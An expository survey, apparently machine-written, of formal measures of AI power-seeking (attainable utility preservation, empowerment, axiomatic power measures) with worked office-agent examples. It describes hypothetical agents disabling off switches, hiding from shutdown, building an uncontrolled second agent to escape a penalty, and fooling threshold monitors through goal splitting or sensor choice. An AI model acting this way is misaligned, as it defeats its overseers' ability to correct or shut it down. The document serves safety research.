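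A losses-only penalty therefore misses most of the ways an agent can gain power. The office agent could take over a budget, collect passwords or win over the IT department without penalty, as long as it could undo each step. It might be penalised only for spending the money, because it could then no longer buy other things. An agent that hoarded its budget would therefore score as more cautious than one that spent it on its assigned job.

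Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains as well as losses mainly because of shutdown. If a company is about to switch an agent off, doing nothing leaves the agent able to achieve almost no goals. Hiding from the company raises the agent's attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone is zero and the agent has no reason to accept correction.

The disadvantage, as Krakovna and colleagues note, is that penalising every change can also stop an agent from making useful ones. It also makes AUP an odd measure of power-seeking, because an agent that gives away its budget can pay as much as one that acquires it. A gains-only penalty would match the ordinary meaning of power-seeking better, though it would do nothing to prevent damage. The two office actions score as follows under each rule:

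| Rule | A: money goal, 100 to 110 | B: trust goal, 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes, common divisor | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| All changes, separate divisors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Losses only, common divisor | 0 | 0.005 |
| Losses only, separate divisors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gains only, common divisor | 0.099 | 0 |
| Gains only, separate divisors | 0.1 | 0 |

A monitor that flagged scores above 0.05 would flag A under four of these rules and B under two, but both under only one.

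### Compared with what

The baseline determines what counts as a change. A natural choice is the state the agent started in, but then the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have been an irreversible change.

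Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. In another test, an agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

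AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for each change only once. But the result still depends on what would happen by default. Suppose the administrator is gradually forgetting about the office agent, so that its attainable utility for the trust goal will fall from 1 to 0.5 unless it sends a thank-you note. Sending the note keeps attainable utility at its starting value of 1, which is 0.5 higher than if the agent did nothing. If the designer divides by the goal's own baseline, which is now also 0.5, the note scores 1, ten times as much as taking over the budget.

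The default can also leave harm unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

Resetting the comparison at every step also reduces the total penalty for gradual gains. If the office agent raises its money goal from 100 to 200 in one step, the penalty is $100/101$, or 0.99. If it does so in ten steps of 10, the divisor grows with its wealth, and the ten penalties total about 0.71.

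Looking just one step ahead can also greatly understate how much an action changes attainable utility. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that must disable its off switch within two steps to stay on. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it remains on. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is just 1. Comparing staying on with being off would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at a discount factor of 0.996. To address this, they simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and the no-op, and compare the results.

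### Results in gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used five small grids, each with its own possible side effect. An agent could push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. Turner and colleagues gave the AUP agents 30 random auxiliary goals and changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
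|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

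The second row is the clearest evidence for penalising gains as well as losses, since the agent that ignored gains failed only the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in an off-switch test with the never-acted baseline. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, while agents penalised for all changes left it alone.

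Relative reachability did worse than AUP here, apparently because the tested version penalised only losses and used the never-acted baseline, rather than because it counts states. The AUP variants with those features failed the same tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains.

These results provide little evidence about exchange rates. The random goals all had the same range, no variant used separate divisors, and no test made an agent choose between unlike resources.

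### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and may disturb fragile green cells along the way. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops the scale term for these experiments and averages the changes over the auxiliary goals, though its main experiments use only one such goal.

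They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each screen it had seen into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from different situations, and another 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

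| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell protected green cells better than AUP did in the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes on its own, the agent with this simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

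One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They suspected that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the damage.

Using only one goal avoids weighing goals against each other, but the relative weights of everything on the screen then depend on a network trained to compress images rather than to reflect what matters. The units of the auxiliary reward also matter again, because without a divisor, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues found that agents stopped moving when $\lambda$ was too high. The scores measure damage to green cells, so they don't show whether AUP would stop an agent from accumulating money or contacts.

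### What later work has done with it

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) offers a reason for choosing some auxiliary goals over others. It models an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and concludes that the agent should stay able to achieve a wide range of objectives that might be the true one. Keeping this ability is similar to preserving the option value of Fisher's undeveloped land, and it suggests giving more weight to more plausible objectives. That weighting makes sense for avoiding regret, but less sense for measuring dangerous power, since an implausible objective can still be harmful.

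*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP for agents that can't observe everything. Each auxiliary goal is scored from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the average change in the scores the agent expects. The shared range prevents a goal measured in large numbers from dominating the penalty, but somebody has to decide where each scale ends, as with the ranges in a composite index. For example, say action A changes money by 10 units and action B changes trust by 0.5 units. If the money scale ends at 1,000 and the trust scale at 1, the scored changes are 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks worse. If the trust scale ends at 100 instead, B's change is 0.005, and A looks worse.

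Nayebi uses separate terms, rather than this average, for the most important protections, which are deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. Each of these terms takes priority over the AUP penalty, which takes priority over the task. The agent therefore can't make up for disabling the off switch by having little effect on everything else. But the auxiliary goals within the AUP term still trade off against each other.

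*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts $\lambda$ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. The method reduced ethical violations in the MACHIAVELLI text games while preserving reward. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty, adjusting it changes how cautious the agent is but not how much each overseer counts relative to the others. An overseer that scores actions from 0 to 100 can still easily outweigh one that scores from 0 to 1.

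An agent may also be able to gain power without changing its own attainable utilities. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which the agent builds a second agent that it doesn't control, and the second agent gains the power. This avoids a penalty on gains but not a penalty on losses, because the first agent must still keep its own abilities. For example, the office agent could set up an independent program with a large budget and the same task, and its own score would barely change.

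AUP can miss other people's losses for a similar reason. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. If the office agent locked every employee out of accounts that were useless for its auxiliary goals, it could receive no penalty, even though the employees could no longer do their jobs.

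## Empowerment: measuring control in bits

Unlike AUP and POWER, empowerment doesn't require anyone to choose goals. It measures how many different results an agent can reliably bring about and perceive, expressed in bits, the unit of information theory. A budget that makes eight results possible therefore scores the same as a friendship that makes eight possible. However, someone still has to decide which results count as different.

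### Actions as messages

Information theory describes a sender who transmits a signal and a receiver who gets a possibly garbled version of it. The entropy of a variable $X$ measures how uncertain we are about its value before we see it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. The mutual information between the sent signal $A$ and the received signal $S$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

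$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Mutual information depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel capacity is its highest possible value under any pattern of use.

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this idea to agents. They treated an agent's actions as the sent signal and its later sensor reading as the received one. An agent's $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its next $n$ actions to its sensor reading afterwards:

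$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\ S_n).$$

Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

If there is no noise, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S)$. This is highest when the agent makes all $k$ possible results equally likely, which gives $\log_2 k$ bits. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or move one cell in four directions can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively. Extra actions add empowerment only if they lead to different results, so an agent with a hundred actions that all seem to have the same result has an empowerment of zero.

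For a noisy case, suppose the office agent can ask the administrator to open one of two servers, but the administrator opens the wrong one 10% of the time. If the agent makes each request half the time, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know the request, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the agent's empowerment is about 0.531 bits. (The two requests work equally well, so no other pattern does better.) If the administrator instead forgets 10% of the requests and opens neither server, the empowerment is 0.9 bits. The agent gets what it asked for just as often, but an open server now always shows which request it made.

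An administrator who opens a server at random gives the agent 0 bits of empowerment. One who always opens the server the agent didn't ask for gives it the full 1 bit, because the agent can get either server by asking for the other.

### One unit for sugar, status and money

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted empowerment to work as a measure for any organism. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, they list the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account, and ask, "Can these functions be unified?" They answer that all three provide more options. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they write that such quantities all "quantify the options available to an organism or agent", which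 would mean that bits can measure all of them.

(Polani has also called information a "currency of life". As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it, this refers to the cost of processing information, not to a rate of exchange between advantages.)

Bits have some advantages over the units of a composite index. Suppose the office agent can use its budget to choose among eight results and the administrator's goodwill to choose among four, where doing nothing counts as one of the results in each case. The budget is worth 3 bits and the goodwill 2. If the agent can use both at once without either affecting the other, it has 32 possible combinations, or 5 bits. If it can use only one of them, it has 11 possible results, or 3.46 bits. The designer of an index has to choose whether to add or multiply, but with bits, the way the resources combine follows from what the agent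 can do with them.

The scale also has a natural zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An office agent that the company had switched off would also score 0 bits, whereas its POWER under uniform rewards was 0.5.

Empowerment can also measure knowledge. Suppose two commands open two servers, but the agent doesn't know which command opens which, and both arrangements are equally likely. Each command is equally likely to open either server, so the agent's empowerment is zero. An agent with a map of the systems can choose which server to open, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues define a version of empowerment that averages over the situations an agent can tell apart, and report that being able to tell more of them apart never lowers the score. In this example the map is worth 1 bit, the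 same as a favour that lets an agent with no other options choose between two results.

Bits measure how many results an agent can produce, not how much those results matter. Paying a supplier a day early and stopping every payment in the company each count as one result. Klyubin and colleagues call it empowerment's "greatest power" that nobody has to assign meaning to the states. In one of their examples, an agent's ability to make a flash of light in the dark and see it counts whether or not it is useful. That may be harmless in a theory of how eyes evolve, but in a company it means that control over the canteen menu can score higher than control over the payroll if there are enough possible menus.

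### Sensor, resolution and horizon

How we apply empowerment can change which resource is worth more. Suppose the office agent starts with no influence and can either take over an account or win over four colleagues. With the account, it could leave any balance below \$100,000. With the colleagues, it could choose which of them do it a favour, which gives 16 combinations, but arranging the favours would take 20 steps.

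| What the sensor records | Time horizon | Account | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours, and the balance in units of \$10,000 | 20 steps | 3.32 bits | 4 bits |
| Favours, and the balance in units of \$1,000 | 20 steps | 6.64 bits | 4 bits |
| Favours, and the balance in units of \$10,000 | 5 steps | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Only the balance, in units of \$10,000 | 20 steps | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

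A monitor that flagged any gain above 3.5 bits would flag only the colleagues in the first row, both in the second, and neither in the last two.

The sensor determines which results count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which produces the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one also feels one's hands move. They define what an agent does solely by what the agent itself perceives. If a person can make a particular neuron in their brain fire but never notices the effect, this adds nothing to their empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might see that they control it.

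This makes sense for an animal choosing what to do, but less so for a company worried about its software. If an office agent could halt the payroll but never see the result, the measure would not count that ability. The company could use its own records as the sensor instead, but it would have to decide which records to include.

In an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid containing a box it could push. When the sensor recorded only the agent's position, the agent's five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When the sensor also recorded the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although the agent could push the box in the same way in both cases.

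A coarse sensor can also hide large differences in ability. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, which limited its empowerment to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Once the agent could jump far enough, its empowerment reached this limit from all six starting places they tried, so the ability to jump even farther could not have increased it.

Recent work makes the choice of sensor explicit. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, study agents whose actions interfere with each other. They describe the future state as a list of numbers and multiply it by a sensor matrix, which selects the parts of the state that each agent seeks to control. For a single agent and a single number, their approximation reduces to

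$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{c^2P}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits},$$

where $c$ is the entry in the sensor matrix, $P$ is the strength of the agent's actions and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the sensor. Say that the number is the administrator's goodwill, with $P = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. If $c = 0$, control over the goodwill is worth nothing. If $c = 1$, it is worth 1 bit, and if $c = 10$, it is worth 4.12 bits. The entries therefore work much like the weights in an index, at least when the noise stays the same.

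The method also limits the total strength of each agent's actions. This is reasonable when all the actions are similar, such as pushes on a pendulum. In an office, someone would have to decide how many emails use up as much of the limit as moving \$1,000.

Shah and colleagues also argue that the choice of sensor affects how agents behave. In their simulation, 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, and the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner (a different Turner), agents that maximised the number of different scenes they could see flew together in one direction. This comparison offers some support for the argument, but the two studies also used different kinds of actions and different methods of calculation, so the sensor may not explain the whole difference.

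Resolution matters most when a quantity can vary continuously. Each time the sensor records the office agent's balance ten times more finely, the account contributes 3.32 more bits. If the sensor records every cent, the account contributes 23.25 bits, nearly six times as many as the four colleagues. If a quantity is continuous and there is no noise, empowerment can be infinite.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose a partial solution in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. They want to compare machines by empowerment per joule, and they require researchers to report the resolution or noise model and keep it the same for every system. Their checklist also covers the time horizon and which uses of energy count. They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

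Fixing the resolution would stop a developer from making an agent look weaker by recording its balance less precisely, and would make comparisons between two agents with bank accounts much fairer. But we still wouldn't know whether \$1,000 is the right unit to compare with one favour. The colleagues would always be worth more than the account if everyone used units of \$10,000, and always less if everyone used units of \$1,000.

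The horizon, which Klyubin et al. describe as the measure's foresight, determines how much time a resource has to become useful. On an open grid, empowerment grows slowly as the horizon gets longer, but it jumps when an object the agent can move comes within reach. Changing the discount factor in POWER gradually changes the value of slow resources, whereas under empowerment the four colleagues are worth nothing at a horizon of 19 steps and 4 bits at 20.

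### Nine bits of useless control

A person can have a lot of empowerment and still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig show this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person standing in a hub wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board of seven toggles, which are irrelevant to all four goals. A robot can either open the rooms and freeze the toggles, or free the toggles and block the rooms.

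With the toggles free, at each step the person can flip one of the seven or wait. That makes eight choices per step and $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stay there, or wait throughout. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block all four rooms.

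The result doesn't depend much on the details. Here Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, while the original definition counts only what the sensor shows at the end. The toggles still score higher when only final states count, with 6 bits against 2.32 for the rooms. With four goals, five toggles are enough to score higher than the rooms at any horizon, and the gap grows without limit as one adds toggles or steps.

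The designer could solve the problem by choosing a sensor that records only which room the person is in. The toggles would then be worth 0 bits and the rooms still 3.70. But the designer would first have to know that the person cares about the rooms and not the toggles, and empowerment was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a quantity called goal revelation to connect empowerment with measures that use goals. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens, or how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching. If the four rooms are equally likely goals and the person walks straight into the one they want, the observer learns 2 bits. If only the toggles work, nothing happens whichever room the person tries to enter, so the observer learns nothing.

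They prove that attainment sets a lower bound on revelation and empowerment sets an upper bound. If a person would nearly always attain whichever goal they pursued, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer could nearly always identify the goal from the outcome. A high capability-based score, which rises with the chance of attaining each goal, therefore guarantees a minimum amount of revelation. Revelation can't exceed the information that passes from the person's actual actions to the world, because the goal affects the world only through those actions. That information can't exceed empowerment, which is the most that any pattern of actions could transmit.

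The chain doesn't hold in reverse. The toggles provide 9 bits of empowerment with no goal revelation, and revelation is possible without attainment. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the outputs of the two requests, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

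A person who noticed the rewiring could make the opposite request, as the office agent could with an administrator who always opened the wrong server. Empowerment assumes that people make the best possible use of their controls, so the rewiring doesn't lower it. That assumption is reasonable with two buttons, but less so with a keyboard whose keys have been shuffled.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how often the measures disagree in examples that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits.

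The mean rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.751, so the two measures put about seven out of eight pairs of states in the same order. They agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Disagreements were usually small, since the state with the most goal revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

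Comparing empowerment with the chance of attaining goals is more relevant to measuring power. The guaranteed minimum of revelation rises with the capability-based score, so the two rank the states identically. The correlation between this minimum and empowerment was 0.581, so the two measures ranked about one pair of states in five in opposite orders.

These figures probably overstate how well the measures would agree elsewhere. The simulation had nothing like the useless toggles or the rewired interface, because every outcome was a possible goal and matched its own goal. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

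### Measuring without guessing goals

Supporters of empowerment can reply that the toggles look useless only because someone has already listed the goals. Suppose the toggles control text size and contrast on a screen, and the person has poor eyesight. A measure based on the four rooms would give the other interface a perfect score even if the person couldn't read the screen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of goals would give different numbers, and they don't consider goals outside the list. Empowerment can't leave out a goal in this way if the sensor records the relevant results.

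People also often value options without having a goal in mind. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) argues that a task-independent measure gives an agent a reason to act sensibly when it has no task. A maze built by Klyubin and colleagues provides some evidence for this. The cells with the highest ten-step empowerment tended to be those closest on average to the rest of the maze, and these are good places for an agent to wait when it doesn't yet know where it will have to go.

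However, the sensor in the maze recorded only the agent's position, which was all that mattered there. If the agent had also carried a board of switches that the sensor recorded, its empowerment would have been higher everywhere, and might have been highest in a dead end where the board had extra switches. The maze therefore supports using empowerment when the sensor already records the right things, but it doesn't show how to compare unlike resources such as a budget and a friendship.

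Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a desired state if that state offers few options. An office agent that has spent its budget on its assigned job may have fewer options than one that kept the money. Their warning is a good reason not to use empowerment as the agent's objective, but it doesn't count against empowerment as a measure of power, since an agent that has spent its budget usually has less power.

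Thorstad's Dreamland is a harder case. An agent that can choose among a thousand distinguishable ways of counting sheep has an empowerment of 9.97 bits, while an agent whose budget allows nine possible results has 3.17 bits. A modeller using POWER could correct this by choosing goals that reward all the ways of counting sheep equally. The only remedy with empowerment is a sensor that gives the same reading for all of them, and choosing that sensor means judging that their differences don't matter.

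For a robot, physics may determine part of this choice, because cameras and motors have a limited precision that engineers can measure. Takahashi and Hayashi rely on this when they treat empowerment as a property of a machine and its surroundings. But the precision of an office agent's sensors is a poor guide to which results matter. Its software can read a bank balance to the nearest cent, but may record the administrator's goodwill only as a friendly reply.

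## Choosing a rule by axioms

POWER and empowerment each start from a formula, and users find out afterwards which exchange rates it implies. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead start with conditions, or axioms, that a measure of a person's power should meet, and derive the formulas that meet them. They sketched the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and gave fuller proofs in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to protect human power, but the formulas can also be applied to the office agent.

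### From capability to power

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the sales forecast has run. An agent's capability for a goal is the probability that it would attain the goal if it pursued it, discounted for delay. If the agent is in state $s$, its capability for goal $g$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal already holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without it,}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

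where $s'$ is the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, an even chance of attaining a goal in exactly two steps gives a capability of $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.405$. The expectation uses a model of what the agent would actually do, mistakes included, whereas POWER assumes the best possible policy.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

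If an agent has capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 for three goals and the exponent $\zeta$ is 2, its power is $\log_2(0.81 + 0.25) \approx 0.08$ bits.

### What each condition rules out

Neutrality requires a rule to treat all the goals on the list alike, so it excludes any weights. For example, an 80% chance of halting the payroll counts the same as an 80% chance of changing the canteen menu.

Power must also rise, without jumps, whenever the capability for any goal rises. So a measure can't count only the agent's best goal, because greater capability for the second-best goal would then add nothing. It also can't be the number of goals that the agent has at least a 90% chance of attaining, because that number would jump when the chance for a goal reached 90%.

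Independence requires that when some goals are equally attainable in two situations, how attainable they are does not affect which situation gives the agent more power. Suppose a designer thinks that a server and the data to run on it are useful only together, and so multiplies the chances of getting them, then adds the chance of getting a printer. If the data is certain, an agent with an 80% chance of the server and a 20% chance of the printer scores 1.0, and an agent with a 40% chance of the server and a 50% chance of the printer scores 0.9. If both agents have only a 50% chance of the data, they score 0.6 and 0.7, so the order reverses, which independence does not allow. To satisfy independence, the designer would have to list "get the server and the data" as a separate goal.

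Adding a goal that the agent can't attain must leave its power unchanged. This excludes averaging, since capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.7, and an unattainable third goal would lower the average to 0.47. It also excludes multiplying the capabilities, because the product would fall to zero, as it did in the multiplied index for an agent with no contacts. The only measures that meet all the conditions so far add up a separate contribution from each goal and may then rescale the total.

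The reliability condition requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, moving 0.1 from a goal at 0.3 to a goal at 0.6 must increase power. A plain sum fails this condition because it stays at 0.9. The sum of the squares rises from 0.45 to 0.53.

Delay invariance means that the ranking of situations stays the same if all capabilities shrink by the same factor. Suppose each goal contributed $x + x^2$ to the score, where $x$ is the capability for it. One sure goal would score 2, and two goals at 0.6 would score 1.92. If a delay halved every capability, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.78, reversing the order. Only contributions proportional to $x^\zeta$ avoid such reversals, and the reliability condition requires $\zeta > 1$.

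Additivity requires that power in the whole be the sum of power in its two parts when the parts don't affect each other and every goal combines one goal from each, just as 3 bits from the budget and 2 from the goodwill made 5 bits of empowerment. This condition requires the logarithm. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two situations gives an agent more power, but it changes the size of the difference. Going from one sure goal to two adds one bit, and so does going from 100 to 200, so a monitor that flags gains in bits would treat both changes alike.

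### The price of reliability

The 2025 paper illustrates the reliability condition by comparing a choice between two sure outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Each toss can produce either of two different outcomes, so the agent can choose a toss that gives any one of four outcomes a 50% chance. The sums are $2 \times 1^\zeta = 2$ for the sure outcomes and $4 \times (1/2)^\zeta$ for the tosses. With an exponent of 1, both choices are worth one bit. With an exponent of 2, the sure outcomes are worth one bit and the tosses are worth zero. Matching two sure outcomes would then take eight outcomes at 50%, or 16 with an exponent of 3.

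The exponent therefore sets an exchange rate between having more goals within reach and being surer of attaining them. Suppose the office agent's budget gives it a 60% chance of attaining any one of ten goals, because suppliers are unreliable, while the administrator's goodwill gives it four goals for certain:

| Exponent | Budget | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (excluded) | 2.58 bits | 2 bits |
| 1.5 | 2.22 bits | 2 bits |
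| 2 | 1.85 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1.11 bits | 2 bits |

The axioms allow any exponent above 1, so they don't settle which resource gives the agent more power.

The exponent also affects the value of knowledge. The agent that has commands for opening two servers, but doesn't know which opens which, has an even chance of opening the server it wants, so its power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.5^\zeta) = 1 - \zeta$ bits. With a map of the systems it has 1 bit, so the map is worth $\zeta$ bits. A favour that turns one fixed result into a choice between two is worth 1 bit whatever the exponent. Under empowerment, the map and the favour had the same value, but with an exponent of 2 the map is worth twice as much as the favour.

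Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent $\zeta$ to 2, partly for symmetry. Suppose that exactly one of four goals will come about. A person who can choose which one has 2 bits of power. If the same goal comes about whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If chance picks one of the four, they have $2(1-\zeta)$ bits, which is $-2$ when $\zeta = 2$. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature having all the power, so it seems fitting that the score is as far below zero as the score for full control is above it.

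But the person has no influence in either of the cases without a choice. Replacing the lottery with a fixed result raises their measured power by 2 bits, whereas then letting them choose between two sure results adds only one. With an exponent of 1, the lottery and the fixed result would both score 0, as they do under empowerment, but the reliability condition excludes that exponent. (Heitzig's later paper with Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, allows it.)

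Because capability accounts for mistakes, extra options can reduce an agent's power. Suppose an agent choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option it wants as any other single option. With $k$ options, it picks correctly with probability $10/(9+k)$. If the exponent is 2, its capability is 0.72 bits with two options, 1.47 with nine and $-0.25$ with a hundred. A hundred contacts could therefore be worth less than nine to an agent that often asks the wrong person.

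The reliability condition also depends on the earlier choice of how to define capability. Heitzig and Potham state six axioms for capability and choose the simplest of the many formulas that satisfy them. The axioms would also allow a formula that gives an even chance a capability of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, before discounting. An exponent of 2 would turn this back into 0.5, so the two coin tosses would tie with the two sure outcomes.

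### Ten near-copies of a goal

Because of neutrality, splitting goals can reverse the ranking of two resources, as it did with the budget and the machine. It can also change which actions a monitor flags. Suppose a list has five goals that depend on money and five that depend on the administrator's trust, and the office agent has a capability of 0.5 for each. Action A would raise the five money capabilities to 0.8, and action B would raise the five trust capabilities to 0.7. Someone then replaces one trust goal, "get a server restarted", with ten near-copies, one for each server. Trust now accounts for 14 of the 19 goals, or 74% of the list instead of half. With an exponent of 2, the gains in power are:

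| Action | Original list | List with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| A: more money | 0.83 bits | 0.50 bits |
| B: more trust | 0.57 bits | 0.77 bits |

A monitor that flagged gains above 0.6 bits would flag only A with the original list and only B with the longer one.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest dropping the separate list of goals and treating every state of the world as a possible goal. But, as with POWER, the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the model records the condition of each server separately, the set of goals will again include near-copies.

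Another possible repair is to make similar goals share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) develops such weights for benchmarks that combine an AI system's scores on many tasks. A designer first specifies how far apart any two tasks are. Near-copies then get nearly equal weights, and adding one barely changes the weights of distant tasks. In the office list, the money goals would keep about half of the total weight, provided the designer placed them far enough from the server goals. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) similarly requires that, when an AI system learns from human feedback, adding near-copies of existing alternatives should not greatly change what it learns to reward.

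This repair seems sensible, but it gives up two of the axioms. Neutrality fails because a goal's weight now depends on what the goal is and how close it is to others. Indifference to unreachable goals fails because every goal gets some weight and the weights add up to 1, so an unreachable goal takes weight from reachable ones. The designer also has to judge how close goals are to each other. Restarting server 3 is obviously similar to restarting server 4, but it is less obvious whether paying a supplier is closer to hiring a contractor or to earning the supplier's trust.

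### When money buys access

Additivity holds only for parts of the world that don't affect each other, and money and social ties usually do. Suppose the office agent can spend its budget on one of three purchases or keep it, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. It can also get access to one of three servers or to none, which gives another 2 bits. If these choices were independent, the agent would have 4 bits in total. But if the administrator expects a bribe that takes the whole budget in return for access, the agent can make one of three purchases, get access to one of three servers, or do neither. That leaves seven combinations, or 2.81 bits.

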